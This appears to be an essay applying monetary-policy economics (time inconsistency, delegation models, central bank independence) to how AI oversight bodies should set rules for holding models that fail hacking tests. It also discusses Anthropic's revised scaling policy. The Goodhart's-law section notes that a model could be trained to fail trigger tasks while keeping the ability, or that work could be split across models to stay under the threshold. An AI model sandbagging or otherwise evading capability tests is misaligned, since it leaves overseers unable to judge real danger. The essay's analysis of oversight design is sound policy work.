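Suppose the true expected harm is 60 and the public benefit is 50, so release would leave the public 10 worse off. A biased overseer that gives half weight to the lab's earnings of 30 calculates 50 − 60 + 15 = 5 and approves the release. A mistaken overseer reads the test results as showing harm of 40 and also approves it. Either one would send the lab the same letter as the honest overseer in the earlier case.

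These problems need different remedies, though. A secure budget or a ban on taking jobs at labs might reduce bias, but it won't help an overseer who misread a test. Reducing error requires better tests or a second team to check the first. Neither kind of remedy helps with the model whose harm really is 40, because an unbiased, fully informed overseer would still release it. A binding rule does help in that case, and it also helps against bias by leaving a biased official less to decide. But if the drafters set the limit in the wrong place, the rule repeats their error every time it is applied.

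A designer can tell the cases apart by imagining a well-informed stranger with no stake in the outcome making the decision on the day. If the stranger would also break the earlier promise, the problem is time inconsistency. Dated records also help. If the testers' own estimate showed that release would do net harm and the board released the model anyway, that suggests bias. If the estimate showed a small net benefit and the board had promised to block release, the promise was time-inconsistent. Error usually becomes clear only later, when the estimates prove wrong.

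### Four cures

The most direct solution is a binding rule that removes the tempting option. In the textbook's example, many governments say they will never negotiate over hostages. A kidnapper who believed this would have no reason to take hostages, unlike one who expected the government to give in. In the lab example, a statute could forbid release without the safety work, whatever the overseer thinks in autumn. Such a rule can still vary with circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat "no flood relief" rule from one that sets different responses for different situations. But whoever can amend the statute faces the same temptation as the overseer. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller (2025) remarked in *Thank you, John* that even rules can be abandoned when that becomes the best thing to do.

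Reputation can sometimes replace a rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), a central bank that breaks its promise gains today, but the public then expects the discretionary outcome in the next period. With the inflation figures above, the bank gains 0.33 now and loses 0.5 in the next period, so it keeps its word if it values that period at least two thirds as much as this one. In Barro and Gordon's version, the benefit of surprise inflation rises in proportion to its size, which makes the gain and the later loss equal before discounting. A bank that values the next period even slightly less than this one will therefore break a promise of zero inflation. It can credibly promise only a rate between zero and the discretionary rate.

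Blocking the unsafe model leaves the public 10 worse off, but if the block convinces the next lab to do its safety work, the public gains 25 on that model. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if the overseer values the next case at more than 40 percent of this one. A handful of labs releasing several models a year seems a good setting for building a reputation for toughness. But an overseer can lose that reputation when the person who earned it leaves. Waller recalls wondering in the early 1980s whether the Fed would have to start again once Paul Volcker, the chairman fighting high inflation, left. America's CAISI lost its director within months in 2026. A reputation for toughness is also worth little if the overseer thinks the current model matters more than all the later ones.

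In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker gives output half the weight society does, 0.25 instead of 0.5, inflation falls from 1 to 0.5 and society's loss from 1.5 to 1.125. But such a banker also does less to steady output and jobs when a shock hits, a drawback this simple version leaves out. Waller notes that the government must also be unable to fire the banker for this.

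The equivalent for AI is an overseer whose head worries about harm more than most people do. If the head counted each unit of harm as one and a half, they would count the unsafe model's harm as 60 and block it, and the safe model's as 7.5 and release it. The lab would know this and do the safety work. But the same head would also block a useful model with an expected harm of 36 that no safety work could reduce, and the public would lose a net benefit of 14.

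Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) changed the banker's pay rather than the banker's preferences. The government charges the banker a penalty *t* for each unit of inflation, which lowers the discretionary inflation rate to *Lak* − *t*. In the example, setting *t* = 1 brings inflation to zero. Because the penalty is proportional to inflation, the banker still responds to shocks just as society would want, which avoids the drawback of Rogoff's approach.

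A similar contract could make an overseer's head lose something worth more than 10 to them each time they release a model whose developer skipped the safety work. They could still release the useful model with the unavoidable harm of 36 without penalty. But the contract needs a measure that nobody can dispute. Inflation nearly meets that standard, but the amount of safety work a lab has done does not.

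### Could officials simply decline to cheat?

Some economists thought the problem was exaggerated. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that nothing forces a central bank to chase a surprise boom. A bank that understands the model knows the boom won't come and can stop trying to create it. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had seen no sign of this temptation while he was there. Central bankers like these aim for normal output, which makes both *k* and inflation zero in the model.

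Governments resist similar temptations in other areas. Once somebody has invented a drug, society would gain from letting every manufacturer copy it, but Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose running patent policy that way. In a 1983 comment on Barro and Gordon's paper, John Taylor said that society seemed to have found ways around other well-known cases of time inconsistency.

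This reply works well for central banks but is weaker for an AI overseer. A central banker who declines to cheat gives up a boom that would have faded once the public learned to expect it. An overseer who blocks the unsafe model gives up a real benefit of 10, while customers wait for the product and the lab tells the press what they are missing. Some officials would hold firm anyway, particularly if they expected to deal with the same lab again in four months, but a design that relies on this depends on who holds the job.

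McCallum also objected that Walsh's contract only moves the temptation from the central bank to the finance ministry, because the government has to enforce the penalty and also likes booms. For AI, a minister would have to punish the head of the oversight body for allowing the release of a popular model that, at the time, did more good than harm.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Labs also make promises about their own future conduct. A well-documented test case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. It committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. This precommitment was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could revise the policy, and the second version had a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if another developer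 went ahead without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it clearly leads the field, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong case for its own safety. It also added regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself.

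Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more advanced models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful labs pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

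In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the change mainly as learning from design flaws. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of those thresholds, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. Still, such pressure is the danger of attaching a huge consequence to one finding, and the danger was greater here because Anthropic would both make the finding and suffer the consequence.

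Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the commitment and that abandoning it would make later coordination between labs and governments harder. The post quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic staff had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast. But Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to drop it, as long as people held it to account. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice.

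Time inconsistency partly fits this case. The promise to pause brought many of its benefits early. Anthropic says the promise encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed. Habryka argues that it also made working at Anthropic more socially acceptable. None of those benefits depended on an actual pause in 2026, while the burden of keeping the promise still lay ahead. Anthropic was then in a similar position to the government once the inventor has finished the drug.

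Learning also fits part of what happened. The two explanations differ on whether the company, knowing what it knows now, would make the same promise again. It would if the promise was time-inconsistent, because the promise served its purpose, but not if the promise was a mistake. Karnofsky plainly says that it was a mistake and that a less ambitious policy would have been better from the start. But a company that was simply reneging would say the same, and its staff might sincerely believe it. The timing doesn't help much to distinguish the two either, because a flaw in a rule tends to become visible when the rule is about to bind, which is also when breaking it becomes attractive.

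Outsiders can learn a little more by asking when each reason became known. The ambiguous biology results were largely new information, since Karnofsky says the original approach overestimated how much the world would learn from capability tests. Competition from less careful labs was already a known concern in 2023, when METR, the evaluation group with which Karnofsky had developed the idea of such policies, discussed what a cautious company should do if others rushed ahead. The security problem wasn't entirely new either, since Karnofsky already doubted in 2023 that a company could protect its models from state hackers if AI advanced very quickly. The evidence is mixed, and competition, the reason the policy puts first, seems the least new.

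Later conduct is also evidence, but it takes time to appear. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, without citing any specific incident. McCallum could cite the delay as an example of restraint without a binding rule. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that standard, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

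An overseer that relaxes its own ten-task rule will face the same suspicion, but it can prepare for it with less effort than Anthropic could. On the day it adopts the rule, it can publish the arguments it expects people to make later for dropping it, and say which it has already considered and rejected. "A foreign competitor is about to launch" would surely be among them. If a lab or minister later makes that argument, the overseer can point out that it knew about the problem and adopted the rule anyway.

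## Calculating how much discretion to allow

An overseer that binds itself to resist pressure also limits how much it can use its experts' knowledge. Economists call this a problem of *delegation*, in which someone hands a decision to a better-informed person with different aims and has to choose how much freedom to allow them. A simple version of their calculation puts the loss from pressure and the loss from unused expertise on the same scale.

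### A hold of 50 to 150 days

Suppose every AI model that fails the hacking test needs a hold, and the right length is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 days. Let *s* be the right strictness, where 0 stands for 50 days and 1 for 150. Only the overseer's experts can see *s*, because it depends on transcripts and lab secrets that they can't publish. Pressure makes the overseer prefer *s* − *b*, so if *b* = 0.2, it prefers every hold to be 20 days shorter than it should be. The public's loss is the squared distance between the decision and *s*, so a hold that is 20 days too long or too short is four times as bad as one that is off by 10 days.

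Under a fixed rule, every failed model gets the same hold. The best single choice is the middle of the range, 0.5 or 100 days, and the average loss is

∫₀¹ (*s* − 0.5)² d*s* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

An overseer with full discretion misses by *b* every time, so its loss is *b*². This is less than the fixed rule's loss only when *b* is below √(1/12), or about 0.29. In this example, experts who end every hold 28 days too early still do slightly better than a fixed rule that doesn't use their knowledge.

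A third design lets the overseer choose any hold at or above a floor *f*. The overseer chooses the floor whenever it would prefer a shorter hold, which happens when *s* is below *f* + *b*. In those cases the right strictness averages (*f* + *b*)/2. Raising a floor that is below this average does more good than harm, as does lowering one that is above it, so the best floor equals the average, which gives *f* = *b*. With *b* = 0.2, the floor is 70 days, and it sets the hold for models that need between 50 and 90 days.

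The floor decides a share 2*b* of cases. The errors there spread evenly from −*b* to *b*, and their average square is *b*²/3. In the other cases the overseer still misses by *b*. The loss is

2*b* × *b*²/3 + (1 − 2*b*) × *b*² = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Pressure *b* | Loss, fixed 100-day rule | Loss, full discretion | Loss, discretion above the best floor | Best floor | Cases the floor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
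| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 60 days | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 70 days | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 90 days | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 100 days | 100% |

The floor beats both alternatives until *b* reaches 0.5, when it decides every case and becomes the 100-day rule. Its advantage becomes small well before then. At *b* = 0.4, the experts have a free choice in one case out of five, and the gain over the fixed rule is 0.009. Kaplow pointed out that judging cases one by one usually costs more than applying a rule, so a gain that small might not justify the salaries of a seven-member board.

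To use the table, a designer can estimate *b* from the records described earlier by averaging how far the board's holds fell short of those its testers recommended, leaving out cases where new technical evidence explains the change. If the pressure also affects the testers' recommendations, this estimate will be too low. The estimate can be rough. Setting the floor at *f* when the right level is *b* adds (*f* − *b*)²(*f* + 2*b*)/3 to the loss. With *b* = 0.2, a floor that is ten days too high or too low adds only about 0.002 to a loss of 0.029.

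Pressure may also vary unpredictably from one case to the next. If *b* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single floor is the square root of the average of *b*², about 0.22, which is slightly above the average pressure of 0.2. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that when large mistakes are sufficiently more harmful than small ones, it is best to set one common limit rather than offer different terms to overseers who seem more or less exposed to pressure.

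### From Holmström to central banks

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts his proof that the best design is an interval, or one unbroken range of permitted decisions. The proof assumes that cases are spread evenly, the bias is constant and the loss is the square of the error. In the paper's version the expert leans high instead of low, so the limit is a cap, but the numbers are the same and discretion becomes worthless at a bias of one half.

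Holmström's result rules out menus with gaps, such as allowing 60 days or 120 days but nothing in between, though it doesn't hold in every case. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best set of permitted decisions when biases vary from case to case, and shows that an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. It also applies these results to the design of legislative rules.

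*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) finds a similar limit in household saving. A person knows they will be tempted to overspend, but also that they will later learn something about what they need. The best plan they can impose on themselves always includes a minimum amount of saving. Without it, temptation could lead them to spend more than they would have approved of beforehand in any circumstances, so the freedom to save less than the minimum has no value. An overseer with *b* = 0.2 is in the same position when it would like to impose a 30-day hold, because no failed model in the example needs a hold of fewer than 50 days. The same reasoning supports constitutional spending caps for governments that prefer higher spending than their citizens do.

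Ambrus and Egorov's later *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected two of the paper's results on saving, showing that the best plan sometimes includes deliberate waste. In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009), the waste is paperwork that the expert must complete before making certain choices. A statute could similarly require forty pages of reasons for each hold under 70 days instead of forbidding such holds.

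The closest relative of the overseer's problem is *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005). Their central bank knows something about the economy that the public doesn't, and time inconsistency tempts it to claim over and over that conditions justify a stimulus. In the main example, society's loss is

½[(*U* + *x* − *μ*)² + (*μ* − *θ*)²]

where *x* is expected inflation, *μ* is actual inflation and *θ*, which averages zero, is the bank's private information. *U* is the normal unemployment rate, and the larger it is, the stronger the temptation. If *U* is zero, the bank should have full discretion. As *U* rises, the best policy is a cap on inflation that gets tighter. Once *U* is as large as the distance from the average *θ* to the lowest, the bank should have no discretion at all. The hold example has the same cut-off, since 0.5 is the distance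 from the middle of the range to its end. In both cases discretion stops being useful when the pressure is as large as the furthest that private knowledge could move the right answer from its average.

Athey and colleagues proved that, under a fairly standard condition on how *θ* varies, no contract for such a bank does better than a cap that ignores history. Economists had expected the best contract to make the bank's freedom depend on its past conduct. AI oversight may not satisfy all the assumptions behind this result. Athey and colleagues note that history can matter if the public later gets a reasonably clear signal of what the bank knew, and an incident after a model's release would give such a signal of what the testers knew. They also assume that each period's information is unrelated to the last, but successive models from one lab presumably have a good deal in common. Halac and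 Yared dropped this assumption in a study of government budgets.

### Pressure that rises with the danger

The table uses the same *b* for every case, but a lab will probably fight a 150-day hold harder than a 50-day one. Laffont and Tirole's reasoning about what a lab saves from a buried result supports this. Suppose the pressure is *ks*, so that with *k* = 0.3 the overseer takes 30 days off the longest hold and nothing off the shortest. The loss from full discretion is then *k*²/3, or 0.030.

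Adding a floor makes this worse. It lengthens the holds of the least dangerous models, which the overseer already held for nearly the right time, and doesn't change the holds of the most dangerous ones. No floor helps for any *k* below 0.5, and above 0.5 the fixed rule is better than either kind of discretion.

Public evidence can reduce the loss from discretion. Suppose the test score shows everyone whether *s* is above or below 0.5. The statute can then fix a 125-day hold for the upper half and leave the lower half to the experts. With *k* = 0.3, the fixed hold cuts the loss in the upper half from 0.053 to 0.021. The loss in the lower half stays at 0.008, so the average loss falls to 0.014, less than half the loss under full discretion. Athey and colleagues argue more generally that the limit on a central bank should vary with what the public can observe.

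The overseer can check whether pressure rises like this by plotting the gap between the holds testers recommended and the final holds against the recommended length. A flat line favours setting a minimum hold, while a rising line favours a firm rule for the worst scores.

Pressure can also push every decision towards the middle. A timid board might hold harmless models too long to look careful, and release dangerous ones early to avoid a fight. Suppose it moves only 40 percent as far from 100 days as it should, so its holds run from 80 to 120 days. The loss under full discretion is 0.030, and neither a floor nor a ceiling reduces it. But if the board may impose only 75 or 125 days, it picks the better of the two every time and the loss falls to 0.021. This is an example of a result in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991), which showed that with enough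 disagreement the best decision rule has a jump in it. According to Ball and Gao, allowing only two decisions is then best if the bias changes fast enough from case to case.

### Pressure towards harshness

If ministers or rival labs want longer holds than the evidence supports, the overseer prefers *s* + *b*. The best limit is then a ceiling at 1 − *b*, which is 130 days when *b* = 0.2. The losses are the same as in the table.

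American officials pushed for harshness in June 2026 and for leniency five weeks later, so a designer may not know which way the next push will come. In this example, the designer doesn't need to know. An overseer under pressure to be lenient never wants a hold above 130 days, and one under pressure to be harsh never wants one below 70. A statute can therefore set both a minimum and a maximum, since each has no effect when the other is needed. The average gap isn't enough to choose these limits, because a board that cut 20 days in half its cases and added 20 in the other half would have an average gap of zero. The records also need to show whether each change shortened or lengthened the hold.

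### Mistakes that can't be undone

Squared distance counts a hold that is too short the same as one that is too long by the same amount, which is plainly wrong for some models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, whereas a needless hold only delays a launch. Suppose errors of leniency count *c* times as much as errors of harshness, and the overseer still aims *b* below the right level. The best floor then rises from *b* to *b*√*c*, and discretion has value only while *b* is below 1/(1 + √*c*).

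With *c* = 4 and *b* = 0.2, the floor rises from 70 days to 90. The loss is 0.160 under full discretion, 0.148 under the best fixed rule (now about 117 days), and 0.096 under discretion above the floor. The experts should have no discretion once *b* reaches 1/3, instead of 1/2. If leniency is a hundred times worse, that threshold falls to 1/11, so a board that gives away ten days should have no discretion. A *c* below 1 would lower the floor, and might be right for a model that hospitals urgently need to fix their own security flaws.

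Hiriart and Martimort reach a related conclusion about risky industries in *How much discretion for risk regulators?* In their model, the agency knows more than Congress about potential harm but is too friendly to the firms. They conclude that Congress should give it full discretion when the firm is solvent and partial discretion otherwise. A lab may be rich enough to pay for an ordinary accident, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the worst AI risks are closer to the case for partial discretion.

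Estimating *c* means asking how many days of needless delay the public would accept to avoid one day of dangerous exposure. Engineers can predict the consequences of each error, but the Commons committee wanted elected politicians to answer questions like how much those consequences matter. If a single error could cause unlimited harm, no value of *c* describes it properly.

### An overseer that knows little more than the public

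The example assumes that experts see *s* perfectly, but real testers, with ten days and a benchmark that may be out of date, see much less. If their confidential evidence explains only a quarter of the variation in the right hold length, their best estimates run from 75 to 125 days instead of from 50 to 150. The remaining uncertainty adds the same loss to every design, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Discretion then becomes worthless at *b* = 0.25 instead of 0.5, and full discretion does worse than the fixed rule once *b* exceeds about 0.14.

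An overseer with no private knowledge should have no discretion if it faces even slight pressure. Athey and colleagues use this to challenge people who think central banks know little that markets don't but still want them to have wide discretion. They also ask why society gives monetary authorities so much more discretion than environmental regulators.

An overseer could test how much its private knowledge is worth by giving one panel the full file and another only the published information, then asking both how long a hold should last. If their answers rarely differ by more than a few days, the overseer has little private expertise to justify discretion. If they differ a lot, someone still has to check later which panel was right, because secret evidence can mislead the people who see it.

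However, limiting an uninformed overseer's discretion may keep it uninformed. In Ball and Gao's model, the expert starts out not knowing *s* and must work to learn it, but has little reason to do so without much control over the decision. When the bias is small, their best design limits choices in the direction of the bias and also forbids those close to what an uninformed expert would choose. For example, if a board would impose 80 days without reading the file, the rule could forbid anything between 70 and 90, so the board would have to read the file to know which side to choose. Ball and Gao also find conditions under which a slightly biased expert is better than an unbiased one, because forbidding those middle choices does less harm.

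Overseers can also turn private knowledge into public facts. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, observe that a regulator can inspect a trained algorithm before anyone uses it, which is impossible with a human decision-maker's judgement. A rule can therefore depend on how a particular system behaves before it causes harm. Inspection may be expensive, but discretion adds less with each fact that a rule can use directly. Errors in the tests would reduce the gain from inspection.

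### A rule-writer with leanings of its own

Lobbyists can reach the legislators who choose the floor as easily as they can reach testers. Suppose the legislature prefers *s* − *g*. If it writes a fixed rule, it will set it at 0.5 − *g*, and the public's loss will rise from 1/12 to 1/12 + *g*². If it writes a floor, it will set the floor at *b* − 2*g*.

If *b* = *g* = 0.2, the legislature leans as far as the overseer. Its fixed rule is an 80-day hold, under which the public loses 0.123. If it allows discretion instead, it agrees with the overseer's decisions and so sets no floor that would change them, and the public loses 0.040. This loss is smaller because the overseer's holds, though too short, are still longer for the models that need it. At least at this level of pressure, captured legislators do more damage through a fixed rule than by leaving a captured overseer alone. If *g* is larger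 than *b*, they would want a ceiling on holds to stop the overseer from being as strict as it would like.

Legislators can also interfere after the decision. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studied a principal who delegates decisions to a series of experts over many periods. When the experts' bias was small, letting them decide up to a threshold was best for almost any distribution of cases. Complete delegation could be best only if the principal was impatient enough, presumably because an impatient principal can't be relied on to let an unwelcome decision stand. A minister facing an election soon might be that impatient.

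So the argument for binding an overseer depends on *g* being smaller than *b*. That may well hold if legislators write the rule before anyone knows which lab will fail the test first, but *g* may well be larger if they write it during a fight over one launch. If the testers proposed a trigger of eight completed tasks in a draft, the published rule sets it at ten, and nobody filed a technical reason for the change, the two extra tasks are a rough measure of *g*.

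## Learning from central banks

Governments have tried both expert discretion and fixed rules in monetary policy. Since the late 1980s, dozens of legislatures have given control of interest rates to officials whom politicians can't easily fire. Other governments tied their central banks to a fixed rule for money growth or the exchange rate. The results bear on two questions that the designer of an AI oversight body should treat separately: whether experts make better decisions when politicians can't pressure them, and whether a simple rule would have done better than the experts.

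### Independence and inflation

Economists had to measure central bank independence before they could test its effects. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti graded the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, scoring sixteen features from 0 to 1. These covered the governor's appointment and dismissal, the power to set policy, the bank's official goals and the limits on its lending to the government. Industrial countries with higher scores tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries the scores weren't linked to inflation, but the turnover of governors helped to predict it. Governors in Argentina lasted about thirteen months on average. Anyone judging the independence of an AI oversight body should therefore check how long its heads have actually stayed, as well as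 the term in the statute.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) is the best-known study linking central bank independence to low inflation. It combined two existing indices of independence for sixteen rich countries and compared them with average economic performance from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence showed no relationship with growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get low inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment. But the study covered only sixteen countries, and they differed in many ways besides the independence of their central banks.

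Newer datasets follow each country over time, which lets researchers control for fixed differences between countries. Ana Carolina Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World* (2016) scored the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez then studied 118 developing countries in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) and found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation there too, especially in the more democratic ones. In *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024), Davide Romelli counted 370 reforms across 155 countries over the century to 2023 and found that the movement towards independence had picked up again since 2016. This trend shows that the idea is popular with legislators, but not whether it works.

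### Other explanations for low inflation

Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that political opposition to inflation mostly explains both low inflation and the laws that make central banks independent. He thought a central bank can fight inflation only if a powerful group wants it to and will defend it, and he identified that group as the financial sector. Where that sector has political influence, a country tends to have both low inflation and an independent central bank. Once Posen added a measure of the sector's opposition to inflation, the index of legal independence no longer explained much. But he inferred the sector's influence from indirect evidence, such as whether a country had a federal constitution, so his measure may have picked up something else.

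If Posen was right, AI overseers are in a worse position than central banks. Banks that have lent at fixed rates lose when inflation rises, so the industry closest to the central bank has a reason to defend a strict central bank. The AI industry usually gains from lenient oversight, and the potential victims of a cyberattack aren't organised.

Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron tested a wider set of explanations for inflation in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). They compared average inflation in some sixty countries between 1973 and 1994, controlling for openness to trade, political instability, public debt and past inflation. With these controls, central bank independence explained little, while trade and political stability explained a good deal. Their sample included many developing countries, where Cukierman and colleagues had already found that legal independence was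 a poor guide to independence in practice. Political instability may also weaken a central bank's independence, in which case controlling for it hides part of the effect of independence.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, examines where a new central bank law makes a difference. Reform lowered inflation most in countries where courts and legislatures placed moderate limits on the executive. Countries with strong limits had less of a problem to fix, and a president who faced very weak limits could ignore the new law. The paper also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses control of monetary policy compensates with other policies, such as higher spending. A government that can't influence an AI overseer may also turn to other tools, and the export controls that Washington imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 show that such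 tools exist.

In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies of how central bank independence affects inflation. They found a real effect even after correcting for journals' preference for significant results, which exaggerates the average. In a separate paper the same year, they allowed the effect to vary across more than 100 countries and found it significant in only a minority of them. Both findings are consistent with legal independence lowering inflation in some countries and doing nothing in others. A reasonable reading of the literature is that a protective statute helps where somebody can enforce it, though nobody has established by how much.

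### Pressure that researchers could observe

Indices of independence measure how well the law protects a bank, which is only indirect evidence about political pressure. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) measures pressure more directly, using the country reports that commercial forecasting firms wrote about 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. On average, about a tenth of the banks were reportedly under pressure from their governments, nearly always to loosen policy. Banks with strong legal protection were pressured too, and inflation tended to be higher after pressure was reported. Pressure that stayed private wouldn't appear in these reports, so the true share is probably higher.

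*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, though only for one country. Thomas Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules to count personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton had six. A meeting isn't necessarily pressure, because a president may have good reasons to talk to the Fed during a banking crisis. Drechsel therefore used a period when the motive is known. In 1971 Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before the next year's election, and some of their conversations are on tape. Drechsel's statistical model isolates the kind of shock that explains the surge in contacts at that time, then estimates how such shocks affect the economy in general.

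Drechsel found that pressure to ease raises prices strongly and persistently. In the working paper, he estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8 percent. The effect on activity was weak and negative in the earlier version, and Drechsel wrote in ProMarket that output falls in the parts of the sample where it responds clearly. The Barro and Gordon model predicts this combination of higher inflation and no boom. The size of the price estimate deserves some caution because it relies heavily on one episode, and 1971 was also the year Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed price controls.

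Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, got the lower interest rates he wanted by replacing central bank governors. He believed that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists believe they reduce it. The central bank was independent by statute, but a 2018 decree let the president replace its governor at will. Erdoğan removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the third of them two days after the bank raised its main interest rate to 19 percent. The next governor cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of 2021 and 8.5 percent by early 2023. Inflation rose from about 16 percent to a peak of 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices jumped worldwide that year, but few countries had inflation nearly that high. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new team, which had raised the rate to 50 percent by March 2024.

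### Money targets and Goodhart's law

Rules have their own history of failure. Milton Friedman wanted central banks to expand the money supply by the same percentage every year, whatever else was happening. The case for this rests on an identity. If *velocity* is the number of times the average dollar changes hands in a year, then approximately

inflation = money growth + velocity growth − output growth.

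Suppose a rule fixes money growth at 5 percent. If velocity is steady and output grows by 3 percent, prices rise by 2 percent. But if banks start paying interest on current accounts, people keep more money in them, and velocity falls by 4 percent, the same rule makes prices fall by 2 percent, and a recession probably follows.

Something like this happened in the early 1980s. The Fed began controlling money growth more closely in October 1979 and gave up three years later, after new kinds of account had made the figures hard to interpret. Canada's central bank dropped its target for M1, a narrow measure of money, at about the same time. "We didn't abandon M1, M1 abandoned us," said Gerald Bouey, its governor.

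In 1980 the British government set a target of 7 to 11 percent growth for a broad measure of money, which then grew by nearly 20 percent. This was partly because the government had just lifted a limit on banks' deposits, and business that had moved elsewhere to avoid the limit came back into the measured total. Policy was tight enough to help cause a deep recession, and inflation fell from about 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983, but anyone relying on the target would have thought policy was far too loose.

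Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had described the general problem in 1975. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. This can happen without cheating. British banks broke the link between the money figures and inflation by taking their business wherever the rules allowed. The ten-task trigger for AI models relies on a similar link, between completing ten of the test's twenty hacking tasks and being dangerous. A lab could break that link deliberately, by training a model to fail at tasks of that type while leaving the underlying ability intact. It could also break it innocently, by moving to a product design in which several models share the work and none completes more than nine tasks.

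Germany's central bank set targets for money growth from the 1970s until the euro arrived. This is the rule most often cited as a success, and Germany had some of the lowest inflation in Europe while it was in place. But the bank felt free to break the rule openly. It missed its targets about half the time, and when money grew too fast, it told the public why and what it intended to do.

### Currency pegs and the crisis of 1992

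A currency peg is easier to check than a money target, since anyone can look up the exchange rate. In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism and promised to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks. Britain hoped to borrow the German central bank's reputation for low inflation. Then German reunification led that bank to raise interest rates, and Britain had to keep its own rates high in a recession to support the pound.

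In 1992 traders could see that Britain's promise to hold the pound's exchange rate had become expensive to keep, and they bet that the government would break it. On 16 September the government raised its main interest rate from 10 percent to 12, announced 15 for the next day, and left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism that evening. Within about four months the interest rate was down to 6 percent. Italy left as well, while France kept its peg but had to accept much wider limits in 1993. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff found only a handful of sizeable economies with open financial markets that had held a fixed exchange rate for five years or more.

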